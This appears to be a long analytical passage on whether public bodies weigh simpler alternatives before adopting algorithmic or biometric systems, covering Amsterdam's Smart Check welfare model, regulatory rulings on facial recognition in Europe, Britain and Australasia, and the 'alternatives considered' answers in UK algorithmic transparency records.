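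The city then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision", and the city has repeatedly delayed a promised report on bias in the human process. The city also did not test other options that people had suggested. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled a colleague's idea of spending the money on more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city had compared the model only with the caseworkers, so it had no third option ready when the model failed.

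### Serving more people or predicting better

Hiring more staff can do more good than a better model, though it often looks more expensive. Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils and 50 tutoring places, and tutoring would help half of the pupils. Filling the places by lottery helps 25 pupils on average. If a predictor picks the pupils and about 60% of those it picks would benefit, tutoring helps 30. Improving the predictor to 70% would raise that to 35. Keeping the old predictor and adding nine places would also help about 35 (60% of 59). The choice depends on whether the better predictor costs more than nine places.

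Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned this into a general rule. He defined the prediction-access ratio as the gain from serving slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. Write α for the share of people the programme can serve, and γ² for the share of the variation in benefit that the predictor explains. Where the benefit is a quantity that follows a normal distribution, such as points on a test,

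prediction-access ratio = γ ÷ α.

In the district, α is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. If the predictor explains 9% of the variation, γ is 0.3 and the ratio is 6. Serving one more pupil in every hundred, which takes ten extra places, then does about six times as much good as raising γ by 0.01. At £400 a place, ten places cost £4,000, so improving the predictor is better value only if raising γ by 0.01 costs less than £4,000 ÷ 6, or about £670. Improving a predictor in a public service usually means collecting more data about people through surveys or tests, which can easily cost more than that and intrude on their privacy.

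Perdomo found that access usually matters even more when the benefit is all or nothing, as when someone either finds a job or doesn't. The ratio is then √(1 − γ²) ÷ α^(1/(1 − γ²)). With the same figures it is about 26, and the better predictor is worth buying only if it costs less than about £155.

The rule also means that an inaccurate predictor can be good enough to leave as it is. When places are few, even a rough ranking finds people who would benefit, and the most useful next step is to add places for the people just below the cut-off. The advantage of adding places shrinks as they become less scarce.

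Perdomo sets out the model's limits. The model assumes that most people would benefit from the service, that officials know what each improvement costs, and that they can estimate how much each person would gain, which is hard in practice. It also counts only the average benefit, so it gives no extra weight to the worst off. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* describes such results as products of stylized theoretical models. The most important limit is that the rule applies to handing out something beneficial. Smart Check handed out investigations, so "serving more people" would have meant investigating more innocent applicants. For tutoring, job training or home visits, an alternative analysis that doesn't consider adding places has probably missed the strongest option.

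### What a sound comparison needs

The baseline matters most, because a weak one makes almost any system look good. British officials, for example, have used random selection as the baseline for a model that checks benefit claims. Beating random selection shows that a model has learned something, but not that the model is needed. Amsterdam used a harder baseline, its own caseworkers. A fuller analysis would also compare the system with a simple rule based on the few most informative facts, as in the Fragile Families benchmark, and with extra staff on the same budget.

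All the options also need to be judged by the same measure of success, and none of them should be able to influence it. Amsterdam's labels came from its own staff, and the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective. A model trained and tested on such labels gets credit for agreeing with the staff even when they are wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around a similar problem with jailed defendants. A project team that can't work around it should say that it doesn't know which option is better.

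The trial should cover the whole process, as the Swedish one did, because a score has no effect until someone acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore predictions that conflict with their own priorities. If a council tested only whether its AI tool ranks messages correctly, it could buy the tool and then find that the plumbers were still visiting tenants in the old order.

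The team needs to count errors separately for each group of people, and it has to decide which errors matter before it sees the results. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for Smart Check's first version show why.

| Smart Check, first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
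| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants whose applications didn't deserve investigation were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken, so an official who looked only at the third row would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, an imperfect model can't be equal on every row. The city defensibly chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, but adjusting the model for nationality made it less fair to full-time parents. The same table for the caseworkers, and for any simple rule on the list, would show whether an alternative does better or just harms different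 people.

Costs should include building, testing and monitoring the system, as well as what else the same money could buy. If a caseworker costs €70,000 a year, Amsterdam's €535,000 would have paid for more than seven years of a caseworker's time. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check first that a complex model is more accurate than simple models and experts in the setting where it will be used, and then to ask whether any gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost of creating, testing and understanding it.

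Public bodies now have practical guides for this work. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, set out four steps. An agency first chooses a problem and sets measurable goals and baselines. It then lists possible solutions, including ones that involve no technology, evaluates them, and publishes its reasoning. Any AI option goes through a "fit assessment" with four criteria:

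- evidence that the system works for this particular use, including its strengths over alternatives
- the quality of the data and the ethics of using it
- the agency's readiness to run and monitor the system
- the results of risk assessments

Srinivasan and Laird suggest that agencies set "no-go" conditions in advance and repeat the assessment as the project develops. A check on data quality might have revealed the difference between Amsterdam's training cases and its real applicants before the pilot. They also suggest publishing decisions against AI, which would add to the limited evidence on how often a better alternative exists.

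The guide's weakness is that it provides detailed questions about the AI option but leaves the agency to design most of the separate analysis of non-AI options. A council could write a long analysis of the repair tool and only a paragraph on the extra question. The guide also treats AI as inherently poor at predicting social outcomes such as reoffending. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that complex models seldom predict such outcomes much better than simple formulas, though both can be more accurate than people.

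An outside assessor could check whether the comparison was fair. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which independent experts interview everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects. The experts then grade the work at every stage against a rubric of good practice, beginning with the case for building the system at all. Kim and colleagues note that many existing tools neglect this first stage, which is where a missing alternative should show up. They tried the process on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing help in a public agency, and interviewed six practitioners about it. They found early signs that the process works and can uncover problems specific to each system, but they did not test whether a higher grade leads to better results for the people affected.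 They also found that the timing of the assessment matters. This is especially true for alternatives, because an assessor who arrives after the contract is signed can only report that nobody made the comparison.

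## Decisions by regulators and courts on particular systems

Regulators and judges also usually get involved after the contract is signed, but unlike an outside assessor they can order an organisation to switch a system off. Since 2019 several have done so, partly because a simpler method was available. Most of these rulings concern biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or fingerprints. The GDPR forbids organisations from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

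### Registers, badges and staff clocks

*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) is a ruling by Datainspektionen, Sweden's data protection authority, on a three-week trial of facial recognition at a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden. A camera filmed 22 pupils as they walked into class, and software compared their faces with stored photographs to record attendance. The authority had learned of the trial from the media.

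The school board told the authority that it had tested several methods and that face recognition best met the requirements of the law and the project. It said that taking the register used up ten minutes of every lesson, that the manual register had not always been correct, and that face recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

The authority said only that schools can check attendance in ways that intrude less on pupils. It named no method, though the manual register was an obvious candidate, since pupils who declined to take part had stayed on it. Nor did it ask how many mistakes the register contained or what other methods the board had tried. The board's figures were also open to challenge, because a teacher would have to take about 27 seconds over each name to spend ten minutes on a class of 22.

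Under the strict version of the necessity test, the register would not have counted as an alternative, because the board claimed that face recognition was faster and more accurate. The authority in effect used a tolerant version, but did not say how much accuracy a school should give up. A school with an unreliable register would learn little from the ruling about whether it could use face recognition.

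Datainspektionen fined the board 200,000 kronor, about $23,500, and warned it that its plan to continue would probably break the law. In a risk assessment written before the trial, the board had concluded that the project needed no special risk assessment. The authority also held that the GDPR makes no exception for pilots, so a school can't scan pupils first and use the results to show that scanning is justified. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine on the ground that pupils could not freely consent.

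French judges were more specific about the alternative. In December 2018 the region of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur decided to try face recognition gates for pupils, in partnership with Cisco, at one lycée in Marseille and another in Nice. The system would also track visitors' movements. According to INA's *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2022), the French data protection authority, CNIL, refused the plan on 17 October 2019. The trial never ran.

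Campaigners and a parents' federation had already sued, and the region had not withdrawn its decision, so the judges ruled anyway. In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the Tribunal administratif de Marseille noted that the region wanted to shorten the checks at the gate, stop people using false identities and detect unwanted movements. It held that the region had neither shown nor even argued that staff could not do this "sufficiently effectively" by checking badges, with video surveillance if needed. The word "sufficiently" comes from the tolerant test, and the burden of proof was on the region. The court annulled the decision to launch the trial, and would have done so without the point about badges, because the region had also taken over a security matter that belongs to head teachers.

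The judges' alternative combined badges with ordinary cameras. This approach is worth copying, because an organisation that considers alternatives only one at a time can easily reject them all by finding one fault in each.

In Britain, the leisure centre operator Serco Leisure had staff clock in with face scans, with fingerprints as an alternative at two sites. The UK's data protection regulator, ICO (2024), found that Serco and the trusts it works for had unlawfully used the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites, and had not shown why this was necessary when ID cards or fobs were available.

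Serco had a better argument than the Swedish school because it had already tried other methods. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, the company brought in the scanners after finding that sign-in sheets and radio-frequency cards were prone to error and that people had used them inappropriately. The ICO replied in its enforcement notice that Serco had not shown how widespread the abuse was, or why it could not simply discipline the people responsible. The alternative the ICO had in mind was therefore a card backed by ordinary management.

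The ICO gave Serco and the trusts three months to stop scanning and destroy any data they were not legally obliged to keep. Staff had seen scanning as a condition of getting paid, and nobody had actively offered them another way to clock in. DLA Piper dates the system to May 2017, so it had run for nearly seven years before the order.

In 2021 North Ayrshire Council in Scotland used face recognition to take lunch payments in nine school canteens, affecting 2,569 pupils, according to *Facial recognition technology in schools* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The council suspended the system after the ICO made inquiries. The ICO's *Case study* on the episode says that an education authority must be able to show that the technology is necessary for managing lunch payments, and must consider less intrusive options.

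Chelmer Valley High School in Essex introduced face recognition in 2023 without writing a DPIA. Biometric Update's *UK school reprimanded by ICO for using facial recognition without DPIA* quotes an ICO official as saying that a DPIA is "not a tick-box exercise." The ICO only reprimanded the school, whereas the Swedish board was fined even though it had tried other methods. The ICO's recommendations to the school were voluntary, but ignoring them could count against it later, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO reprimands Essex school for illegal facial recognition use*.

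### Two Spanish assessments

The rulings of Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, come closest to requiring a written alternative analysis, because it has punished organisations for poor data protection impact assessments (DPIAs).

The first case involved the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. In 2021 its organiser, GSMA, let visitors enter mainly by face recognition or by scanning a digital badge while a member of staff compared their face with a photograph. Of 17,462 registered visitors, 7,585 used face recognition. In February 2023 the AEPD fined GSMA €200,000 for failing to carry out a proper DPIA.

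AEPD's *Resolución de recurso de reposición*, which rejected GSMA's appeal, describes the document GSMA had submitted. GSMA wrote it in December 2019 for the following year's fair and did not mention any event in 2021. It had nine sections with yes or no answers and rated every type of risk as zero. GSMA justified necessity by writing that the police required strict identity checks and that manual checks could be slow and unpleasant for visitors. It answered yes on proportionality because meeting the requirements made it necessary to create biometric tokens, the data patterns that the cameras match. This reasoning is circular, since the police had asked for identity checks and GSMA had chosen to do them with biometrics.

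This was clearly box-ticking, because no answer on the form could have led GSMA to a different decision. GSMA could have made a real comparison by timing the face recognition queue against the queue for the other 9,877 visitors, who did not use the system. On appeal, it disputed how many people the system had affected but largely did not address the AEPD's criticism of the missing analysis. The AEPD upheld the fine, adding that a DPIA without its essential elements achieves nothing. It had already complained in its annual report, *Memoria 2021*, that many DPIAs attempt only formal compliance.

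The second case was much bigger and involved Aena, which runs Spain's main airports. Aena tested face recognition in three pilots between 2019 and June 2022, then offered it at eight airports from October 2023. Passengers who signed up could pass security and board using their faces, while everyone else still showed their documents. The pilots had more than 62,000 users, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*.

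Aena consulted the AEPD twice in 2020, and the AEPD suggested the contactless national identity card as an alternative. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* misstates the fine but describes Aena's reply in detail. Aena accepted that the card would identify passengers equally well, but rejected it because it would not improve passenger flow, which was the point of the project.

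The examination board in the earlier example did the same thing when it added a time limit to its aim, which ruled out the card checks. Speed can be a reasonable aim, but it needs figures to support it. Aena would have had to show how long a passenger takes to tap a card and to look at a camera, and whether another desk or two would make up the difference.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, was sceptical of using face recognition to speed passengers through airports. In a May 2024 opinion, it said that organisations must first consider whether less intrusive means could achieve their aim, even if they think the technology especially effective (EDPB, 2025). Aena, the Spanish airport operator, stopped its face recognition programme the next month.

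In November 2025 the AEPD announced that it had fined Aena €10,043,002, all of it for breaching the GDPR's article on DPIAs (BOE, 2026). According to Fox Rothschild's *10 Million EUR Fine Demonstrates Scope of Effort Needed for DPIAs* (2025), the DPIA did not cover the risks to passengers or less invasive options such as ordinary ID checks. The system also stored more personal data than the manual check it was meant to speed up. The AEPD ordered Aena to keep the programme suspended until it completes a proper DPIA. Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025) adds that a valid assessment would have examined necessity, suitability and proportionality.

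Aena (2025) called this a breach of a formal obligation. It said that it had written DPIAs before each programme, that passengers had volunteered and that no data had leaked. It promised to appeal and to restart the programme as soon as possible.

Aena is right that the AEPD fined it €10 million for the missing analysis, not for the gates themselves. The fine therefore gives Aena a stronger incentive to write a better document than to buy more card readers. If Aena times the queues properly, the duty will have worked whether or not face recognition proves much faster. If it returns with the same gates and just a longer document, the duty will have produced only paperwork.

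Passengers could not have judged the earlier file. When someone requested it under Spain's transparency law, Aena objected that airports are critical infrastructure and that details of the system could expose weaknesses (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023). Some of the technical details may well be sensitive, but the reason for preferring a camera to an identity card is unlikely to be.

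The AEPD has also changed its view of biometric access. The airline Iberia told the AEPD that an earlier investigation had found its biometric staff clock lawful. When the AEPD published stricter guidance, Iberia kept the system for a time, partly because replacing it would be expensive, and then described a move to magnetic cards. A port authority used fingerprints in 2009 and facial recognition in 2021. According to the AEPD, the port authority noted in its own DPIA that less intrusive systems without biometrics existed, and an action plan followed.

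The AEPD has since relaxed its position in some settings. ECIJA's *¿Control de acceso biométrico?* (2025) reports that the AEPD used to reject biometric access control almost automatically, because it was highly intrusive and other methods existed, but now accepts that such systems can be viable. One example is a 2025 request to the AEPD from the Guardia Civil, a national police force, about controlling access to one of its sites, where some people also live. The system keeps no central database of biometric data, and the AEPD gave weight to the need for security.

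### Shops that look for known offenders

At a school gate, an office clock or an airport, a person has to stop and ask for something, so the organisation can check a card. Someone banned from a shop for threatening staff can walk in without stopping. The shop's alternatives are guards, printed photographs, locked cabinets and staff who remember faces, and it is much harder to say that these do the same job.

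The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. The system compared every customer's face with a list of people the company considered a risk, and within milliseconds it deleted the data of anyone who didn't match. The cameras probably captured hundreds of thousands of people. In a ruling published in November 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act and called the technology "the most intrusive option" available.

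Australian law normally requires consent to collect biometric data. One exception applies where an organisation reasonably believes that collection is necessary to deal with a serious threat to safety or with suspected unlawful activity. Bunnings relied on this exception and asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the Commissioner's decision. In February 2026 the tribunal agreed with the company on the main point, that it could use face recognition without consent for the limited purpose of fighting very serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. But it upheld the Commissioner's findings that Bunnings had told customers too little and that its privacy policy and procedures were inadequate.

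In judging the same cameras, the tribunal gave more weight than the Commissioner did to the near-instant deletion, which reduces the intrusion, and to the violence that staff faced, which makes anything that works better than a guard more valuable. Bunnings had said that the same group of people caused about 70% of incidents. If so, the task is to recognise particular individuals, and no guard can memorise a long and changing list of faces. The legal wording also helped Bunnings, because it is easier to show a reasonable belief that a measure is necessary than to show that it is necessary.

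In September 2025 the same Commissioner ruled against Kmart Australia under the same law. Between June 2020 and July 2022, Kmart had used face recognition on everyone who entered 28 of its stores, to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. The Commissioner found that Kmart had less intrusive ways of dealing with refund fraud, that the system was of limited use against it, and that scanning many thousands of people not suspected of anything was disproportionate. A person who wants a refund has to come to the counter, where staff can ask for a receipt. The tribunal's reasoning about violence would not obviously help a company whose concern is refund fraud.

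In New Zealand, the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 stores for about six months in 2024, while the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, held an inquiry. The system scanned faces nearly 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and deleted almost all of the data within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. The evaluators compared these stores with stores without the system and estimated that it cut serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults and threats, by 16%.

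Webster reported in June 2025 that the intrusion on privacy was high but that the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level, so the trial complied with the law. He still wanted improvements before any wider use. The trial had also caused harm when staff at a store in Rotorua wrongly told a woman to leave after mistaking her for someone on the list.

This is the best evidence that any organisation in these cases produced, because it measured what happened without the system. However, it didn't measure the strongest alternative. Spending the same money on extra guards might have cut violence by 5% or by 25%, and the 25 comparison stores don't show which, because they kept their existing security.

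New Zealand then made the comparison a general rule. Its Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in force since November 2025, requires organisations to consider whether an alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve their purpose. It also allows a time-limited trial to test whether the technology is effective, an option the Swedish authority had not given the Skellefteå school.

A security purpose does not guarantee that a regulator will accept a system. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes a fine that the AEPD imposed on a Spanish supermarket chain for scanning all its customers to keep out banned people. The chain was Mercadona, which paid about €2.5 million in 2021. Mercadona's purpose resembled Bunnings's, but the GDPR's ban on using biometric data has narrower exceptions than the Australian rule, and a shop's wish to keep out offenders does not easily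 fit any of them.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement barring the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The system had produced thousands of false matches, and staff had followed and accused innocent customers. The law firm Fox Rothschild takes the case to mean that American companies, too, should weigh alternatives in a risk assessment before scanning anyone.

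### Police cameras and a Dutch fraud system

South Wales Police used live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, about 50 times between 2017 and 2019. It may have scanned 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed it had scanned him twice in Cardiff, took the force to court.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds in his challenge to the force's use of facial recognition software. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the software did not interfere with the right to privacy. The force also had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

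Bridges lost on proportionality. That part of his appeal concerned the final balance, in particular whether the court should count the effect on everyone scanned or only on him. It did not depend on whether officers with photographs could have found the same people. A year earlier, the High Court had accepted that the scans were "strictly necessary", a phrase that the EU's judges have since read as requiring police to give reasons in each case. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology.

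The Metropolitan Police faced a similar challenge from Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped in London after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They too argued that the force's policy left officers too free to choose where to deploy the cameras. The High Court dismissed their claim in 2026. British judges have spent years considering how tightly the police must write their rules, but have hardly considered what else a force could do with the same officers and money.

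A police force could answer that question. Each deployment takes a team of officers several hours. The force could record how many wanted people the team arrests and compare this with the number the same officers find by visiting last known addresses. The comparison would need to account for the seriousness of the offences as well as the number of arrests, and for any deterrent effect of cameras in a particular street. These things are difficult to measure, but nothing in the judgments prevents a force from trying.

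Alternatives played little part in the Dutch ruling on SyRI, which is often cited as a victory over a harmful algorithm. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let the government combine up to 17 categories of data, such as tax, housing and benefits records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in a handful of poorer neighbourhoods. Campaign groups argued that the law behind it violated the right to privacy.

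In *NJCM v The Netherlands* (2020), the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do it. But it found that the law behind SyRI, the state's fraud detection system, did not strike a fair balance between that interest and privacy. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system reached its results, and the safeguards did not make up for this. The judges did not base their decision on the availability of a less intrusive way to find fraud. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. An alternative analysis might have helped the campaigners, but a better record of alternatives would not have saved the system, because outsiders still could not have examined it.

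### Comparing the outcomes

| System | Purpose | Plainer option considered | Outcome on that question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå school, 22 pupils | Attendance | Unspecified; manual register in use | Failed | Fine, warning |
| Marseille and Nice gates, nobody scanned | Faster, safer entry | Badges with video surveillance | Failed | Never ran |
| Serco Leisure, over 2,000 staff | Attendance and pay | ID cards, fobs | Failed | Ordered to stop |
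| Mobile World Congress, 7,585 users | Entry | Manual check, already running | No real assessment | Fine |
| Aena, over 62,000 pilot users | Faster boarding | ID checks, contactless card | Inadequate assessment | Fine, suspension |
| Kmart, 28 stores | Refund fraud | Other anti-fraud methods | Failed | Use already over |
| Bunnings, 63 stores | Violence and theft | Ordinary store security | Failed, then passed on review | Use had stopped in 2021 |
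| Foodstuffs, 25 stores | Violence and theft | Stores without the system | Passed | Free to continue |
| South Wales Police, up to 500,000 faces | Finding wanted people | Little discussed | Not decisive | Resumed under new rules |
| SyRI, several neighbourhoods | Benefit and tax fraud | Little discussed | Not decisive | Ended |

The duty to consider alternatives has the most effect where a card or a register plainly does the same job. All five systems for attendance or entry failed, and the two that survived scrutiny of the alternatives, at Bunnings and Foodstuffs, were used to look for violent offenders.

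The availability of an obvious substitute explains this pattern better than the amount of intrusion does. Aena's passengers and most of GSMA's visitors had chosen between a camera and a human check, while Bunnings scanned everybody who walked in. Measured by the number of people scanned unwillingly, the Australian system was far more intrusive, but it passed, helped by the lack of an obvious substitute.

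Calling the aim "security" is not enough either. The French region wanted to stop people entering schools under false identities, and GSMA cited the demands of the police, but in both cases people had to come to a door where somebody could check them, unlike shoplifters. The Guardia Civil site is an exception, since its visitors also stop at a gate. The authority seems to have considered how much harm a mistake could do there, and a false badge can do much more harm at a police base than at a trade fair.

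Two Swedish decisions show a similar contrast. EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires* (2023) reports that the Swedish authority accepted ordinary cameras, without AI, at a Stockholm school during the day because of the risk of fires, but fined the city over other aspects. The authority had refused the use of cameras to take attendance in a Skellefteå classroom. The two systems differ in technology as well as purpose, so the comparison is only suggestive.

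With so few cases, other explanations are possible. The security systems that passed were in Australia and New Zealand, and all the attendance and entry systems were in Europe, so part of the difference may come from the GDPR. Kmart is the best evidence that purpose matters on its own, because it lost before the same regulator and under the same law as Bunnings, which later won on review. That comparison is flawed, though, because the tribunal can overrule the Commissioner and did not decide the Kmart case.

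The rulings are also a poor guide to whether the alternative would have worked. None of the authorities measured how many pupils a Swedish teacher marks present by mistake, or how much Serco lost when staff clocked in for each other. They could rule without these figures because the burden of proof was on the organisation, which is a sensible legal rule. But this means that a finding that "a less intrusive method was available" shows only that the organisation failed to prove such a method inadequate. If Serco's cards did lead to widespread cheating, the order protected 2,000 people's biometric data but left the company with a worse payroll system. Nobody has reported whether they did.

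These cases also do not show how often the duty works. Regulators investigated only after a complaint or a news story, and people notice a camera pointed at their face sooner than a score in a database. Every system here except SyRI recognises faces or fingerprints. None of the rulings is about whether a council needed an AI tool to rank its repairs or an employer needed one to sort applications.

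Most of the rulings also came years after deployment, so they record cases in which the earlier analysis was missing or failed. An organisation that compared a camera with a card before deployment and bought the card would not appear in them. The Marseille case comes closest to a visible success, because CNIL refused the gates before they had scanned any pupils. CNIL and the campaigners deserve the credit for that, since, according to the groups that sued, the region had approved the trial without an impact assessment.

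## What public bodies write when asked about alternatives

Regulators mostly examine an organisation's reasoning after someone complains, but the British register of algorithmic tools shows what officials write without a complaint, because each public record has a field headed "Alternatives considered". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that central departments would have to publish them. That May, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 records from the previous few months, ten of them from local or devolved bodies. *Algorithmic transparency records*, the register's search page, now lists 37 organisations.

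The question of alternatives hardly matters for many of these tools, such as mortgage calculators, tide predictions and the Met Office's weather supercomputer, but it matters more for those that score benefit claims or help police grade domestic abuse.

Seven records, each from a different public body, cover welfare, policing, inspection, tax, vehicle testing, university funding and office work. They are a convenience sample and far too few for a survey, so the counts show which kinds of answer occur but not how common each kind is.

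None of the seven answers compares two or more options on the same measure. Three read "N/A", two mention only other software, and one dismisses the existing method in a sentence. In the seventh, from the record *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions names no alternative and says its other fraud controls work alongside the tool.

### Three answers of "N/A"

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency supervises the garages that carry out the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. Its *MOT risk rating* describes a tool that rates testers and garages red, amber or green so that examiners know whom to visit. Examiners used to go first to whoever had gone longest without a visit. The agency therefore had at least one alternative, its previous method, but officials answered "N/A" when asked about alternatives.

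HMRC, the tax authority, gave the same answer in *VAT Return Analysis Tool*. About 5,500 officers have a licence for the tool, which gathers a trader's VAT history on one screen and flags unusual figures using a standard statistical method. It replaced an older version that produced similar reports in Excel. Answering "N/A" probably did little harm here, because the tool makes no decisions and saves officers from collecting the same data from several systems.

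The Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, had a better reason for the answer. Its *Teaching Funding Allocations* describes a formula, dating from the early 1990s, that shares out teaching money among about 350 universities and colleges. The regulator admits that nobody has a record of the alternatives, but says it has considered competitive bidding for newer funds, such as the one for degree apprenticeships.

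That admission is a decent argument for making officials write the comparison down, even when it changes nothing at the time. Without a written record, a later team can't check whether the original reasons still hold.

### Choosing between AI tools

Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services, is developing a tool that drafts wording for three sections of its reports on children's homes. The tool's record, *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, lists the alternatives as other language models and Microsoft's Power Apps, a low-code system for building software. The team preferred Python, partly because its members already knew it. The answer in *Survey summarisation tool*, the record of another Ofsted tool, opens with the same words. One team may have made the same choice twice, but officials could reuse the shared wording for almost any product built on a language model.

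Ofsted's DPIA for the test phase, completed in August 2025, concluded that use in live inspections would need "demonstrable necessity" and left that harder question to a later assessment. Meanwhile the team is testing the tool on evidence from 20 past inspections, where it can compare the AI drafts with those the inspectors wrote. Testing first means the team will have real figures when it writes the second assessment, but it will also have a finished tool that it wants to use.

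The Department for Business and Trade took a similar approach in DBT's *Redbox*, which describes a chat assistant that helps staff search and summarise documents. Officials explain why they built on open-source code from the Cabinet Office and mention a separate study of Microsoft's Copilot, but they do not discuss whether staff needed an assistant. The department began with the product and looked for a use. In the field on the previous process, officials write that senior leaders wanted "to adopt this innovation" and find out whether it could help colleagues.

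That can be reasonable for a trial, and the department planned a survey, a diary study and a cost-benefit analysis. But the trial, which had about 200 staff, officially ended on 31 March 2025, and the department published the record on 16 October, too late for a reader with a better idea to influence the trial.

### A checklist measured in the wrong field

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police came closest to a proper comparison. Their *DARAT* describes a machine-learning tool that estimates the risk of further harm in the year after a domestic abuse incident and grades it as standard, medium or high. Officers currently use DASH, a 27-question checklist. In the field on alternatives, the forces dismiss DASH in one sentence, saying that it does not weigh factors together and that officers cannot test its predictions.

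The strongest argument for the new tool appears in the record, but outside the field on alternatives. In testing, DASH put only 46.83% of cases in the right category. The first version of the new tool was right about 67% of the time, 20 percentage points more than DASH, and was nearly three times as sensitive to the most harmful outcomes.

The test favoured the new tool, however. The forces scored DASH against outcome definitions they had written for the new tool, and they acknowledge that DASH was not designed to make predictions. They don't report how often they would be right if they called every case "standard". As the Florida reoffending data showed, a forecast like that can look accurate when serious harm is rare. The forces also didn't test a simple formula on the 27 answers officers already collect. They planned to try other classifiers after finalising the first model, and these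 could include a simple formula.

The forces published this record while they were still developing the tool, so there was time for criticism to influence it. They had also taken the project three times to an ethics committee of academics and members of the public.

The table lists each answer beside a suggested non-AI option that officials could have examined. Some of these options might have failed.

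| Tool | Existing or earlier method | Answer on alternatives | An option to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scores for benefit advances | Face-to-face appointments | Other controls are complementary | Appointments for claims chosen by a simple rule |
| Domestic abuse risk | 27-question checklist | Checklist unsuited to prediction | New weights for the checklist's answers |
| Drafts of inspection reports | Inspectors write the first draft | Other language models, Power Apps | A template with standard wording |
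| Office chat assistant | Staff search and summarise by hand | Open-source code, Copilot | Better-organised files and ordinary search |
| University funding | Much the same formula since the 1990s | N/A, no record kept | Competitive bidding, as for newer funds |
| VAT returns | Reports in Excel | N/A | The same screen without the anomaly marks |
| Garage visits | Longest wait since last visit | N/A | Complaints and unusual pass rates |

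### The Universal Credit Advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are on a low income or out of work. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the amount they are due. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total, or about £570 each. Its model scores requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to an official, who decides whether to pay. Officials also receive some low-risk requests and don't know which ones the model flagged, which is a sensible way to stop the score from influencing them.

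In the field on the previous process, DWP says that it used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. In the next field, on alternatives, it says that its fraud controls are "complementary rather than alternatives to the tool". That answer leaves out the face-to-face appointments, a non-AI method the department had used itself.

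Calling the other controls complementary doesn't show how much the model adds either. That depends on whether those controls would have caught most of the frauds that the model flags. The department could find out by checking how many confirmed frauds only the model had flagged.

DWP had discussed alternatives five months earlier, in a fairness assessment also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It rejected doing nothing, because fraudsters are trying to steal the money, and rejected checking evidence from every claimant, because this would be inefficient and would add steps for honest claimants. It did not discuss any option between these extremes, such as appointments only for claims with an unverified identity, or a few simple rules in place of a trained model.

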